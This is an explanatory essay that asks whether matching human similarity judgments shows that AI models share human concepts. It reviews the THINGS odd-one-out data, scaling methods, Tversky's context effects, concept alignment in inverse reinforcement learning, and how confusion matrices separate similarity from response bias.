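# Does human-like similarity structure in AI models indicate human-aligned concepts?

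## The claim and the terms it needs

Similarity structure is the full pattern of which items in a set are more or less alike, for a person, a group of people or a model. Nearly everyone finds a cat more like a dog than like a hammer, and psychologists can use enough comparisons of this kind to map how people mentally arrange animals, tools or colours. They have worked on such maps since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have begun to make them for AI models and compare them with the human ones. When the maps agree, some researchers infer that the model shares human concepts.

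Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, drew this inference from an unusually large dataset. It covered 1,854 everyday objects from THINGS, a public database of object images. About 12,000 people had made some 4.7 million choices online in an odd-one-out task, picking which of three objects was least like the other two. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5, as written descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, as pictures. Newer models have since replaced both. From each model's choices, they calculated 66 dimensions and a weight for every object on each dimension. For example, an almond has a high weight on a food dimension, and a satellite has high weights on electronics and flying. Of these dimensions, 31 from ChatGPT and 42 from Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a dimension from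 the human data, but people's choices also produced dimensions for white, red and black that the models lacked. Du and colleagues concluded that such models "develop human-like conceptual representations of objects", though they acknowledged that these are not identical to human ones.

Others have taken up the conclusion and dropped some of its qualifications. In a news item about the study, *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote that the scientists had "confirmed" it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites the study as part of its evidence for a geometry common to models, brains and human judgment. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) scored 77 models against human similarity data on 128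 THINGS objects and treated the score as a measure of how human-like a model's conceptual representations are.

The news item also quotes He Huiguang, the study's corresponding author, as saying that people who see a dog, a car or an apple take in its size, colour and shape, and also understand its function, emotional value and cultural significance. This is a demanding standard for a human concept, and someone can pick the odd one out of an apple, a pear and a car without using most of this knowledge.

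### Three claims in one

The inference from human-like similarity structure to human-aligned concepts conflates three claims of increasing strength. The weakest, matching judgments, is that the model orders the tested pairs or triplets much as people do. The second, shared features, is that this match arises because the model and people represent the same properties of the items. The strongest, conceptual alignment, is that the model and people use a concept in the same way to sort new cases, draw inferences and learn.

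When people see photographs of a wolf in snow, an arctic fox in snow and a camel on sand, they pick the camel as the odd one out. A model that responds only to white backgrounds also picks the camel, so it matches their judgments without sharing the features behind them. If the wolf is moved onto sand, the model will pick the fox. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a real system that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

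Now suppose a better model represents muzzle, fur, paws and build just as people do, so that it has shared features with them. People also believe that a wolf shaved and dyed to look like a sheep is still a wolf. Those who know that dogs descend from wolves think a pug is more likely than a hyena to share a gene with a wolf, even though the hyena looks far more like one. The model could get both of these wrong, because how alike the animals look in photographs doesn't settle either question. A model can therefore have shared features without conceptual alignment.

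Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) observed the gap between matching judgments and shared features in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier, on the odd-one-out task. The pairwise similarities for people and the network correlated moderately, at 0.55. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, though, both made the same choice while people relied more on what the objects are and the network relied more on how they look. Even dimensions that seemed to correspond did not fully match. For example, the network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh.

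### Why the strongest claim matters for AI alignment

AI alignment usually means trying to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values, because values are about things and concepts determine what those things are. In an example they borrow from developmental psychology, a young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. An adult, who has the concept of volume, knows the amounts are equal. Both may want equal shares and still disagree about which division is fair.

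An earlier paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, gives the argument a formal version. Its setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer works out what someone wants from what they do. Given a person's path ζ, the observer estimates the reward function R behind it:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of how the world works, T. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a simplified picture T̃ instead, and estimate the two unknowns together:

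P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee at a bakery to coffee at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through a building, and Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food. In simulated mazes of this design, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the true one. A hundred people who watched the same routes made inferences much closer to those of the joint method. Rane and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss this mistake can cause. The bound grows steeply with the weight the person puts on the future, because it contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 at a discount rate γ of 0.9 and 9,900 at 0.99.

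Alice lacks a fact about a door, and calling that a missing concept stretches the term somewhat. The mazes show that an observer who misunderstands how a person sees the situation can also misjudge what that person wants. Richer concepts such as fairness or harm plausibly work the same way, but the experiment did not test them. Still, if the argument is right, alignment requires the strongest of the three claims to be true, and Rane and colleagues warn that a correspondence between representations is only a clue that it is true, not a guarantee.

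### Vectors, distances and the metric axioms

At every layer, a neural network turns each input into one or more long lists of numbers, called vectors. In the VGG-16 layer that Mahner and colleagues studied, each image's vector has 4,096 numbers. A language model splits an object's description into several tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector, so Du and colleagues averaged the last layer's vectors over all the tokens. The individual numbers in a vector seldom mean much to a human reader, so researchers look at the model geometry, which is the distances or angles between the vectors for a set of items.

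Two measures are standard. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors x and y:

d(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / ( √(Σ xᵢ²) · √(Σ yᵢ²) )

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank the same items differently. Let x = (1, 2), y = (2, 4) and z = (2, 1). The cosine similarity to x is 1 for y and 0.8 for z, so y is the closer match. The Euclidean distance to x is 2.24 for y and 1.41 for z, so by that measure z is closer.

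Researchers can also ask a model for similarity judgments instead of comparing its vectors, as Du and colleagues did with ChatGPT and Gemini. They used both methods on two open-weight models, with 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, similarities derived from its odd-one-out choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70, while cosines between its vectors correlated at 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Part of Qwen2-VL's gap may arise because Du and colleagues took its vectors only from the visual branch. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use the term "linking hypothesis" for the assumption that a given measurement on a model corresponds to a given human judgment. One such hypothesis links model geometry to human similarity judgments. They point out that the geometry depends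 on the layer, on how the text splits into tokens and on whether a category's vector comes from its name or from an average of its members. A match with human judgments under one choice can weaken or disappear under another.

Anyone who treats dissimilarity as a distance also takes on the rules that every distance obeys, the metric axioms. For a distance δ and any items a, b and c, they are:

- Minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0
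- Symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a)
- The triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c)

The triangle inequality means that if a is very similar to b, and b is very similar to c, then a and c cannot be completely dissimilar. Euclidean distance satisfies all three axioms. The popular "cosine distance", 1 − cos(x, y), violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two shorter distances add up to 0.59, while the longest is 1. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought that human judgments often violate the axioms too. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), he called minimality "somewhat problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling". *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distance models can still fit human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension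 may change with the context.

### From judgments to a map

A model comes with vectors and people do not, so psychologists have to reconstruct a human geometry from what people say or do. The classic method is multidimensional scaling, which Kruskal, in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, defined in 1964 as the problem of representing n objects by n points whose distances correspond to the dissimilarities between the objects. In its nonmetric form it goes like this:

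1. Collect a similarity s for every pair of items, and turn it into a dissimilarity, for example 1 − s.
2. Choose a number of dimensions and place one point per item, at random if need be.
3. Check whether the distances between the points have the same order as the dissimilarities, with the most alike pair closest together and so on. Kruskal's measure of misfit, stress, is √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² ), where d is a distance on the map and d̂ the nearest value to it in a set that does have the right order.
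4. Shift the points a little so that stress falls, and repeat until it stops falling.

If stress remains high, the analyst adds a dimension and starts again. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) scaled judgments of 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They stopped at four dimensions, the fewest at which stress fell below the customary limit of 0.2 in all their data. The resulting map consists of points in a Euclidean space, so its distances obey the metric axioms even if the judgments did not. A good-looking map is therefore poor evidence that people's judgments behave like distances.

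The procedure uses only the order of the similarities, so it leaves open how fast similarity falls as distance grows. Roger Shepard, who pioneered the method, found a regular answer. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, state it for generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new stimulus as to a familiar one: it declines in close approximation to an exponential function of distance on the map. With a suitable unit of distance,

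s = exp(−d)

so that similarity is 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. A small step matters a great deal between near neighbours and hardly at all between items that are already far apart.

Shepard also proposed an explanation. Suppose an animal finds that a berry is edible. Edible berries occupy some region of its mental space, and the animal knows that this berry is in the region but not where the region lies or how large it is. It must estimate the chance that a second berry, at distance d from the first, is also in the region. If the space is a line, the region has length L, and every position that includes the first berry is equally likely, that chance is 1 − d/L, or zero once d exceeds L. Since the animal doesn't know L, it averages over the possible values. If their probabilities follow p(L) = (L/μ²) · exp(−L/μ), the average is exactly exp(−d/μ), and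 a variety of other assumptions give something close.

Most of the early support came from small sets of simple stimuli such as colours, shapes and Morse code signals. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on their photographs with two kinds of question. One group of people had rated how similar two pictures were. Another judged how likely the animal in one picture was to have a made-up enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The exponential law held for both, but the two sets of answers correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise probably lowered these correlations somewhat, as each pair received about nine ratings. But if people's similarity judgments predict their inferences this loosely, a model that reproduces the similarities perfectly could still miss many of the inferences.

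### Mirroring relations without resemblance

*Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970), by Shepard and Susan Chipman, supplied the idea that makes it reasonable to compare 4,096 numbers in a network with whatever goes on in a person who looks at a wolf. Shepard and Chipman looked for a correspondence between the relations among objects and the relations among the mental states that represent them, rather than a resemblance between each thought and its object, as an older view held. The mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light or the taste of a persimmon. They tested this with the shapes of US states and found that people judged the shapes' similarities in much the same way whether they saw only the states' names or their outlines.

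A network and a person can also stand in this second-order relation, even though they have no parts in common, if both place the wolf nearer to the fox than to the camel. Shepard and Chipman could check the mind's relations against real outlines on a map, but a model's score depends on its agreement with human judgments, which may themselves be wrong.

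## Collecting human similarity judgments

To compare a model with people, researchers must first build a human similarity structure from people's answers to simple questions. Those answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked and what other items are shown.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to show people two items and have them rate how alike they are. Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity*, had Israeli students rate pairs of countries from 1 (no similarity) to 20 (maximal similarity). But people may use different numbers for the same degree of similarity, and they also adjust their ratings to the rest of the list. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, cite an experiment by Sjöberg in which people rated a falcon and a chicken as more alike when the list, which was mostly birds, included a wasp instead of a sparrow. Ratings can also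 depend on which item the question names first.

The odd-one-out task has no scale, so people can't differ in how they use one, but each answer contains less information. If someone rejects the hammer from a cat, a dog and a hammer, we learn that the cat and dog are more like each other than either is like the hammer. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2023) counts this choice as two comparisons, one for the cat and one for the dog, and neither indicates how large the difference is. To get a graded score for a pair, researchers pool many trials. *From photos to sketches* defines the similarity of two objects as the share of trials containing both in which people rejected the third object. If a cat and a dog appear together in 40 trials and people reject the third object in 34, their similarity is 0.85.

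In an arrangement task, people arrange pictures on a surface, usually a computer screen, with similar ones close together. The task is fast because one arrangement of 20 pictures yields all 190 pairwise distances. However, people cannot show that they find four pictures equally dissimilar, because no four points on a flat surface are all the same distance apart. Having people arrange several smaller subsets reduces this problem. A single arrangement also cannot reveal violations of the metric axioms, because distances on a flat surface always satisfy them.

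Finally, people can judge which of two pairs is more alike, such as West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal. These judgments give the order of the similarities, which is all that nonmetric scaling requires, and the method works even when the pairs have no item in common. However, the number of possible questions grows very quickly with the number of items.

| Task | Questions for 20 items | Questions for 1,854 items | What it hides |
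|---|---|---|---|
| Rating pairs | 190 | 1.7 million | Differences in how people use the scale |
| Odd-one-out | 1,140 | 1.06 billion | The size of a difference, and any effect of the order of comparison |
| Arranging items | One arrangement | Too many for one screen | Whatever does not fit in two dimensions |
| Comparing pairs of pairs | 17,955 | 1.5 trillion | The size of a difference |

People's similarity judgments seem to be fairly consistent across tasks. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* (De Deyne, 2024) reports that ratings, triads and sorting gave highly correlated results in earlier studies. It contrasts this with a finding by Suresh and colleagues (2023) that the answers of GPT-3, an early language model, did not converge in the same way. A model that matches people on one task may therefore not match them on another.

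### The THINGS dataset and its noise ceiling

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the odd-one-out data that Du and colleagues later used. The 1,854 objects, each shown in one photograph, represent the things that American English has names for. The dataset's 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Smaller image sets also require many judgments. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports over 1.8 million for 600 photographs of materials.

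To fill the gaps, Hebart and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices. It works like this:

1. Give every object 90 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of 90 dimensions.
2. Take the similarity of two objects i and j to be the dot product xᵢ · xⱼ, which is large when both have high numbers on the same dimensions.
3. For a triplet i, j, k, predict that people will reject k with probability exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].
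4. Adjust the numbers until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible, with a penalty that pushes numbers towards zero, and drop any dimension on which every object ends up below 0.1.

Because the result depends on the random starting point, Hebart and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times and kept the most reproducible model. It has 66 dimensions, which one of the researchers inspected and named by hand. An earlier model, fitted to 1.46 million choices, had 49. With more data, some broad dimensions became more specific. For example, a dimension for desserts replaced one for food.

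The 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of choices that were not used in the fitting. Chance is 33.3%, and the highest possible score is well below 100% because people given the same triplet often disagree. Hebart and colleagues measured this limit by showing many people each triplet in three sets of 1,000 random triplets. For each triplet, they calculated the share of people who gave the most popular answer. The average share, called the noise ceiling, was 68.9%, 68.7% and 67.7% in the three sets. No model can beat it, since the best it can do is give the most popular answer every time.

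This calculation makes the ceiling slightly too high, because the same answers determine both which choice is most popular and how popular it is. For example, if three people guess at random, the most popular answer will get 63% of their votes on average, though nobody could predict any of their guesses more than a third of the time. The error shrinks as more people answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, avoided this error with data from 30 people who had all judged the same 1,000 triplets. They left out one person at a time and compared that person's answers with the majority answers of the other 29. The answers matched 67.8% of the time on average, so the error in the simpler calculation must be small. An AI model's score on THINGS should be compared with this figure of about two thirds.

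### When one item changes the others

In an odd-one-out task, the third object determines what people notice about the other two. For example, people notice that a dog and a horse-drawn cart both involve an animal when the third object is a canoe, but that the cart and the canoe are both vehicles when the third object is the dog. Hebart and colleagues argue that using a broad mix of third objects gives a measure of similarity that does not depend on any particular context. But this measure is still an average over contexts, and Tversky had evidence that context can change the similarities themselves.

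Tversky showed people a neutral face above three other faces and asked which of the three was most like it. One group of 50 saw a frowning face and two smiling ones, and 44% chose the frowning face. For a second group, he replaced one of the smiling faces with another frowning one. Only 12% now chose the original frowning face, and the share for the remaining smiling face rose from 42% to 80%. He found the same with countries. Asked which country was most like Austria, people answered as follows:

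| Choice set | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Across 20 such pairs of sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points. Tversky explained the shift by proposing that people sort whatever they see into groups and give more weight to the features that define those groups. When he asked other people to sort each set of four countries into two pairs, 60% paired Austria with Sweden when the set included Poland, and 96% paired it with Hungary when the set included Norway. Psychologists call this the diagnosticity effect.

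Norway may instead have simply taken choices from Sweden, because people who think Austria is most like a Scandinavian country had one option in the first set and two in the second. Sweden and Norway together received 40%, only 9 points less than Sweden alone received in the first set. With 35 people in each group, 9 points is about three people. This explains less of the shift for the faces, where the two frowning faces together received 20%, compared with 44% for the single one.

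Evers and Lakens (2014, *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*) tested this explanation in four preregistered replications, two with Tversky's faces and two with an updated list of countries. As in Tversky's study, people chose the most similar item, but they then ranked all three. Losing choices to another country cannot change whether people rank Sweden above Hungary, but a real change in similarity can. The choices shifted in the direction Tversky had found, by 4.75 points on average. The rankings shifted by −2.9 and 17.5 points for the faces and −1.2 and 1.2 for the countries, and the combined effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the four experiments found a clear effect, which Evers and Lakens could not explain.

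Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Context effects in similarity judgments* that the effect is hard to replicate because an opposite one competes with it. They had 210 people choose which of three spirals was most like a target spiral. Two of the options were equally far from the target in size, one larger and one smaller, and the third varied. People favoured the option on the opposite side of the target from the third when the third was about as close to the target as its neighbour, the option on its own side, as in Tversky's experiments, but they favoured the neighbour when the third was clearly a worse match. Vote-splitting can explain the first result but not the second, because a bad option that takes votes from its neighbour cannot make the neighbour more popular. A second experiment, with lines instead of spirals, found the same switch when the third line was longer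 than the target. It did not find the switch when the third line was shorter, but in that case the lines also failed a check that equal steps in length looked equal.

The most telling evidence comes from a task with only two options, where no third item can split the vote. Goldstone and colleagues showed 58 students a wedge and asked which of two other wedges was more like it. The wedges differed in angle, size and colour, and each of three alternatives was one step from the standard on one dimension, two on another and three on the last:

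| | Angle | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

B is two steps closer to the standard than A on angle, but one step further from it on both size and colour. Likewise, C is two steps closer than B on colour, and A is two steps closer than C on size, but each is one step further away on the other two dimensions. Goldstone and colleagues adjusted the steps for each student so that the three dimensions mattered about equally. Students then chose the wedge with the single large advantage 61% of the time. Many therefore chose in a circle, preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. No fixed set of similarities can produce this pattern, because if B is more like the standard than A is, and C is more like it than B is, then C must also be more like it than A is. The students evidently gave most weight to the dimension on which the two wedges in front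 of them differed most.

### Similar and different at once

Difference ratings are usually the reverse of similarity ratings. When Tversky and a colleague collected both for 21 pairs of countries, the two correlated at −0.98.

Tversky and Gati found that judgments of similarity and difference are not always opposites. They made 20 sets, each with a pair of countries their students knew well and a pair they knew less well. Thirty students chose the more similar pair in each set, and another thirty chose the more different pair. If the two questions were exact opposites, the percentages choosing the well-known pair would add up to 100. They averaged 59.1% for similarity and 54.4% for difference, a total of 113.5%, and the total was above 100 in 14 of the 20 sets. For instance, 67% of the first group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70% of the second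 group chose them as the more different pair.

Tversky and Gati attribute this to people attending more to shared features when they judge similarity and more to distinguishing features when they judge difference. Suppose someone knows 10 features that the two Germanys share and 8 that distinguish them, but only 4 shared and 3 distinguishing features for Ceylon and Nepal. If shared features count double in judgments of similarity, the Germanys score 2 × 10 − 8 = 12 and the other pair scores 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. If shared features count half in judgments of difference, the scores are 8 − 10 ÷ 2 = 3 and 3 − 4 ÷ 2 = 1. The Germanys score higher on both similarity and difference just because people know more about them.

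For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues asked people to pick the most dissimilar of three objects and took the other two to be the most similar. De Deyne's participants also judged triplets, but they picked the most related pair. The two instructions probably give the same answer for most triplets. They are most likely to give different answers when people know much more about some of the objects than others, and a model trained or tested with one instruction could look slightly less human under the other.

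### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). Any two things are alike in countless ways. A wolf and a hammer, for example, both weigh less than a tonne and exist on Earth. Calling two things similar is therefore empty until we say in what respect. But once we do, the word "similar" adds little, since "similar in weight" just means that they weigh about the same. If Goodman is right, the similarity structure that researchers recover from people might only reflect whichever respects happened to come to mind.

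Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, reply that people do not need to be told in which respects to compare two things, because the act of comparing them largely determines the respects. In one of their experiments, people who saw pairs of words separately rated sunrise and sunset as less alike than sunrise and sunbeam. People who compared sunrise with both words at once judged sunset the more similar of the two. Medin and colleagues argue that sunrise and sunset by themselves bring to mind the time of day, on which they are opposites, but that with sunbeam present, people notice how much sunrise and sunset have in common.

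This answers the charge that similarity is arbitrary. Much of Goodman's point still holds, however, because the respects do vary, and people can judge the same pair more or less similar than another depending on what they compare it with. The reply needs evidence that different people settle on the same respects when nobody specifies them, preferably for items with no obvious connection.

De Deyne's remote triads experiment used 100 triads of nouns, such as hyena, radish and somersault, matched for frequency and concreteness but otherwise picked almost at random. No word in a triad was a common association of another. Forty fluent English speakers chose the most related pair in each triad. The preferences of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at above 0.90 (split-half reliability). An earlier study in Dutch had also found strong agreement.

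De Deyne then had GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's most advanced language model, rate every pair in each triad from 0 to 20, presenting the three words in all six orders. The ratings correlated with people's preferences at 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a network built from people's word associations and 0.52 for an older method that derives one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it in text. Surprisingly, GPT-4 did slightly worse on words from the same category, such as fruits or emotions, with correlations of 0.81 for concrete words and 0.77 for abstract ones.

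So people do settle on the same respects in which to compare things, and a language model can predict them. However, the task was about relatedness, which is broader than similarity. De Deyne's instructions to GPT-4 give hot and cold as an example of a pair that scores 20 out of 20 for relatedness but 4 for similarity. People who agree strongly that a hyena has more to do with a radish than with a somersault might not agree as strongly about which two are alike.

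### What averaging removes

A reliability of 0.90 also describes groups better than it describes individuals. If r is the average correlation between two people's answers, the reliability of an average over n people is, by a standard formula,

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the judgments of two people correlate at only r = 0.2 on average, the averages of two groups of 40 people would correlate at R = 0.91. So two people can disagree about many of the triads even though the averages of two large groups would be nearly identical.

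Hebart and colleagues estimated how much individual variation THINGS leaves out by showing some people the same triplet again after 16 to 20 others. The noise ceiling for a person's own repeated choices was 86.3%, compared with about 68% for choices by different people. The 86.3% is an upper limit, since people may remember their answers from a few minutes earlier. Even so, the large gap suggests that much of the "noise" in the usual ceiling consists of real differences between people.

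Researchers routinely average similarity judgments across people. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, for example, uses a single table of dissimilarities for 92 images, averaged over 16 people. Averaging can hide disagreement. Suppose half of a group puts an apple with a fire engine because both are red, and the other half puts it with a banana because both are fruit. In the averaged data, the apple is equally similar to the fire engine and the banana. A model that reproduces this average exactly matches the group's data but not the judgments of any person in the group.

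Averaging can also hide differences between cultures. Zhou and colleagues gave Tversky's faces to Chinese and Australian participants, and Evers and Lakens obtained the counts. Asked which of three faces, one frowning and two smiling, was most like a neutral face, 6 of 30 Chinese participants (20%) chose the frowning one, compared with 14 of 31 Australians (45%). The pooled figure of 33% describes neither group. The samples are small, and drawings of faces are a special kind of stimulus. But a dataset whose objects come from the vocabulary of American English has a cultural slant even before participants make their judgments, and a model that matches those judgments matches one population's average. A high score does not show whether another population has the same concepts.

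### Adding context to a vision model

Most comparisons between models and people give each item one fixed vector, so the similarity of two items is the same whatever surrounds them. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Frieda Born, Tom Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) lets similarity vary with context. Its data came from an experiment in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others in a grid and picked the two most similar to the query. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones, and the model has to identify the rejected image.

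A vision model first turns each image into a vector of 768 numbers. A transformation that is the same for all images then brings these vectors closer to human judgments and gives them length 1. For two such vectors xᵢ and xⱼ and a query image c, the similarity is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where A_c is a matrix that a small trained network calculates from the query. If A_c is the identity matrix, this is ordinary cosine similarity. Otherwise, it gives more weight to some directions and less to others.

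Suppose images have two dimensions, the first for animals and the second for vehicles, with a dog at (1, 0), a canoe at (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart at (0.6, 0.8). The cart's cosine similarity is 0.6 with the dog and 0.8 with the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the query is a deer, and A_c doubles the weight of the first dimension and halves that of the second, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. In a real example with these four kinds of image, people and the context-sensitive model chose the canoe as the odd one out, while the model without context chose the dog.

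Born and colleagues tested three vision models, each in its original form and in a version already fine-tuned on human similarity judgments. In all six cases, adding the query raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation alone. The "up to 15%" in their abstract is a relative gain, from 59.5% to 68.5% for the fine-tuned version of SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

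The gain is evidence that similarity calculated without the context misses much of what is predictable in people's choices. It is weaker evidence of a flaw in the vectors themselves, because people in the original experiment chose the images most like the query, and the context-free model never received the query. A fairer comparison would keep that model's vectors fixed and reject whichever of the three images is furthest from the query. Born and colleagues do not report such a test, so some of the gain may come simply from including the query. They also acknowledge that people never judged the images as triplets. Treating the rejected image as the odd one out assumes that the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rejected one, which may not be true if they resemble the query in different ways.

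The circular choices that Goldstone and colleagues found are a better argument against fixed vectors, because the standard was visible and no fixed similarities could reproduce the answers. How much fixed vectors limit a model in practice depends on the test. On THINGS, where the triplets are random, 66 fixed numbers per object come within about four points of the noise ceiling, so changes of context cannot explain much of people's choices there. A model could score just as well on such triplets and still fail to match people's judgments when a query or conversation makes one feature matter more than the rest.

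## Separating similarity from response bias in confusion matrices

When people mistake one thing for another, the two probably seem alike to them. Psychologists therefore also measure similarity by making a task hard and counting these errors. But the counts depend partly on which answers people tend to give regardless of what they are shown, so a comparison with a model has to separate similarity from this response bias.

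### Errors as a measure of similarity

George Miller and Patricia Nicely published the classic example in 1955. Five women took turns reading out syllables such as "pa", "ta" and "ma", while the other four wrote down which of 16 consonants they had heard. Miller and Nicely added noise or filtered out some frequencies so that the listeners made many errors. They entered the answers in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each consonant spoken and a column for each consonant written down. Correct answers fall on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of error. In moderate noise, listeners often mistook "pa" for "ta" or "ka" but seldom for "ba" or "ma". The noise evidently hid where in the mouth a speaker made the sound, but not whether the speaker's vocal cords were vibrating or whether the sound came through the nose.

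Other psychologists have collected similar tables for capital letters by flashing them too briefly for people to read them reliably. In Ernst Rothkopf's 1957 study of Morse code, people who did not know the code instead heard two signals in a row and said whether they were the same. Each cell of his table holds the percentage of "same" answers for a pair. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, calls the first task identification, in which people see or hear one item and choose its name, and the second discrimination, in which they compare two.

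Errors have some advantages over ratings as a measure of similarity. People don't have to decide what "similar" means or how to use a scale, and if they are trying to be right, they have little reason to give a considered opinion instead of an honest guess. But if a listener writes "ta" whenever she is unsure, every consonant will seem to resemble "ta", even though the errors come from her habit rather than the sounds.

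### The choice model

Roger Shepard and the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce developed a model that separates similarity from such habits. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives it in its usual form. The probability that someone gives answer j to item i is

P(j | i) = b_j s_ij / Σ_k b_k s_ik

Here s_ij is the similarity of i and j, which is the same in both directions, and b_j is the bias towards answer j. The sum runs over all possible answers. An answer is more likely if it resembles what the person saw, or if the person favours it anyway.

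To recover the similarities from the errors, write p_ij for P(j | i) and assume that every item is perfectly similar to itself, so that s_ii = 1. Then:

1. Divide the error rate for item i by its rate of correct answers. Both have the same sum underneath, which cancels: p_ij / p_ii = b_j s_ij / b_i.
2. Do the same for item j: p_ji / p_jj = b_i s_ij / b_j.
3. Multiply the two results. The biases cancel as well:

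s_ij² = (p_ij p_ji) / (p_ii p_jj)

Dividing the first result by the second, instead of multiplying them, gives (b_j / b_i)², so the same four numbers also reveal the bias.

Suppose there are only two items, A and B, with a similarity of 0.25. One person has no preference between the two answers. Another has a bias of 0.8 towards A and 0.2 towards B.

| Biases towards A and B | A called B | B called A | Average error | Similarity from the formula |
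|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 6% | 50% | 28% | 0.25 |

The two people's raw errors are very different, even though they find A and B equally alike. Researchers often average the two error rates for each pair, but this does not remove the bias. The second person's average is still 28% instead of 20%.

Bias can also make two systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a person and a model each identify three items, A, B and C, and both have a bias of 0.8 towards answering A and 0.1 towards each of the others. For the person, the similarities are 0.3 for A and B, 0.25 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C. For the model, they are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so it ranks the three pairs in the opposite order. The person mistakes B for A 66% of the time and C for A 56% of the time, while for the model these rates are 56% and 66%. All other errors are below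 10% for both. Their six error rates therefore correlate at 0.98, almost entirely because both overuse the answer A.

With two items, the formula always gives some answer, because the model has two adjustable numbers (a similarity and a ratio of biases) and there are only two error rates to explain. Larger tables can show that the model is wrong. For any three items, it implies that

p_ij · p_jk · p_ki = p_ik · p_kj · p_ji

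so the product of the error rates must be the same in both directions around the triangle. A table of 16 items has 240 error rates, and the model has 135 adjustable numbers with which to fit them.

Johannesson compared how well several models fitted published tables. In one experiment, by Kornbrot, the payoffs encouraged listeners to underestimate loudness. The choice model's average relative error was 0.19, against 12.2 for a method that averaged the two error rates of each pair. For two sets of confusions among four symbols, the choice model's errors were 0.01 and 0.03, and the averaging method's were 0.64 and 0.28. The choice model has a few more adjustable numbers, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. For confusions among 12 colours, however, a version of the choice model that also required the similarities to fit a spatial map did worse than averaging, with an error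 of 0.70 against 0.31.

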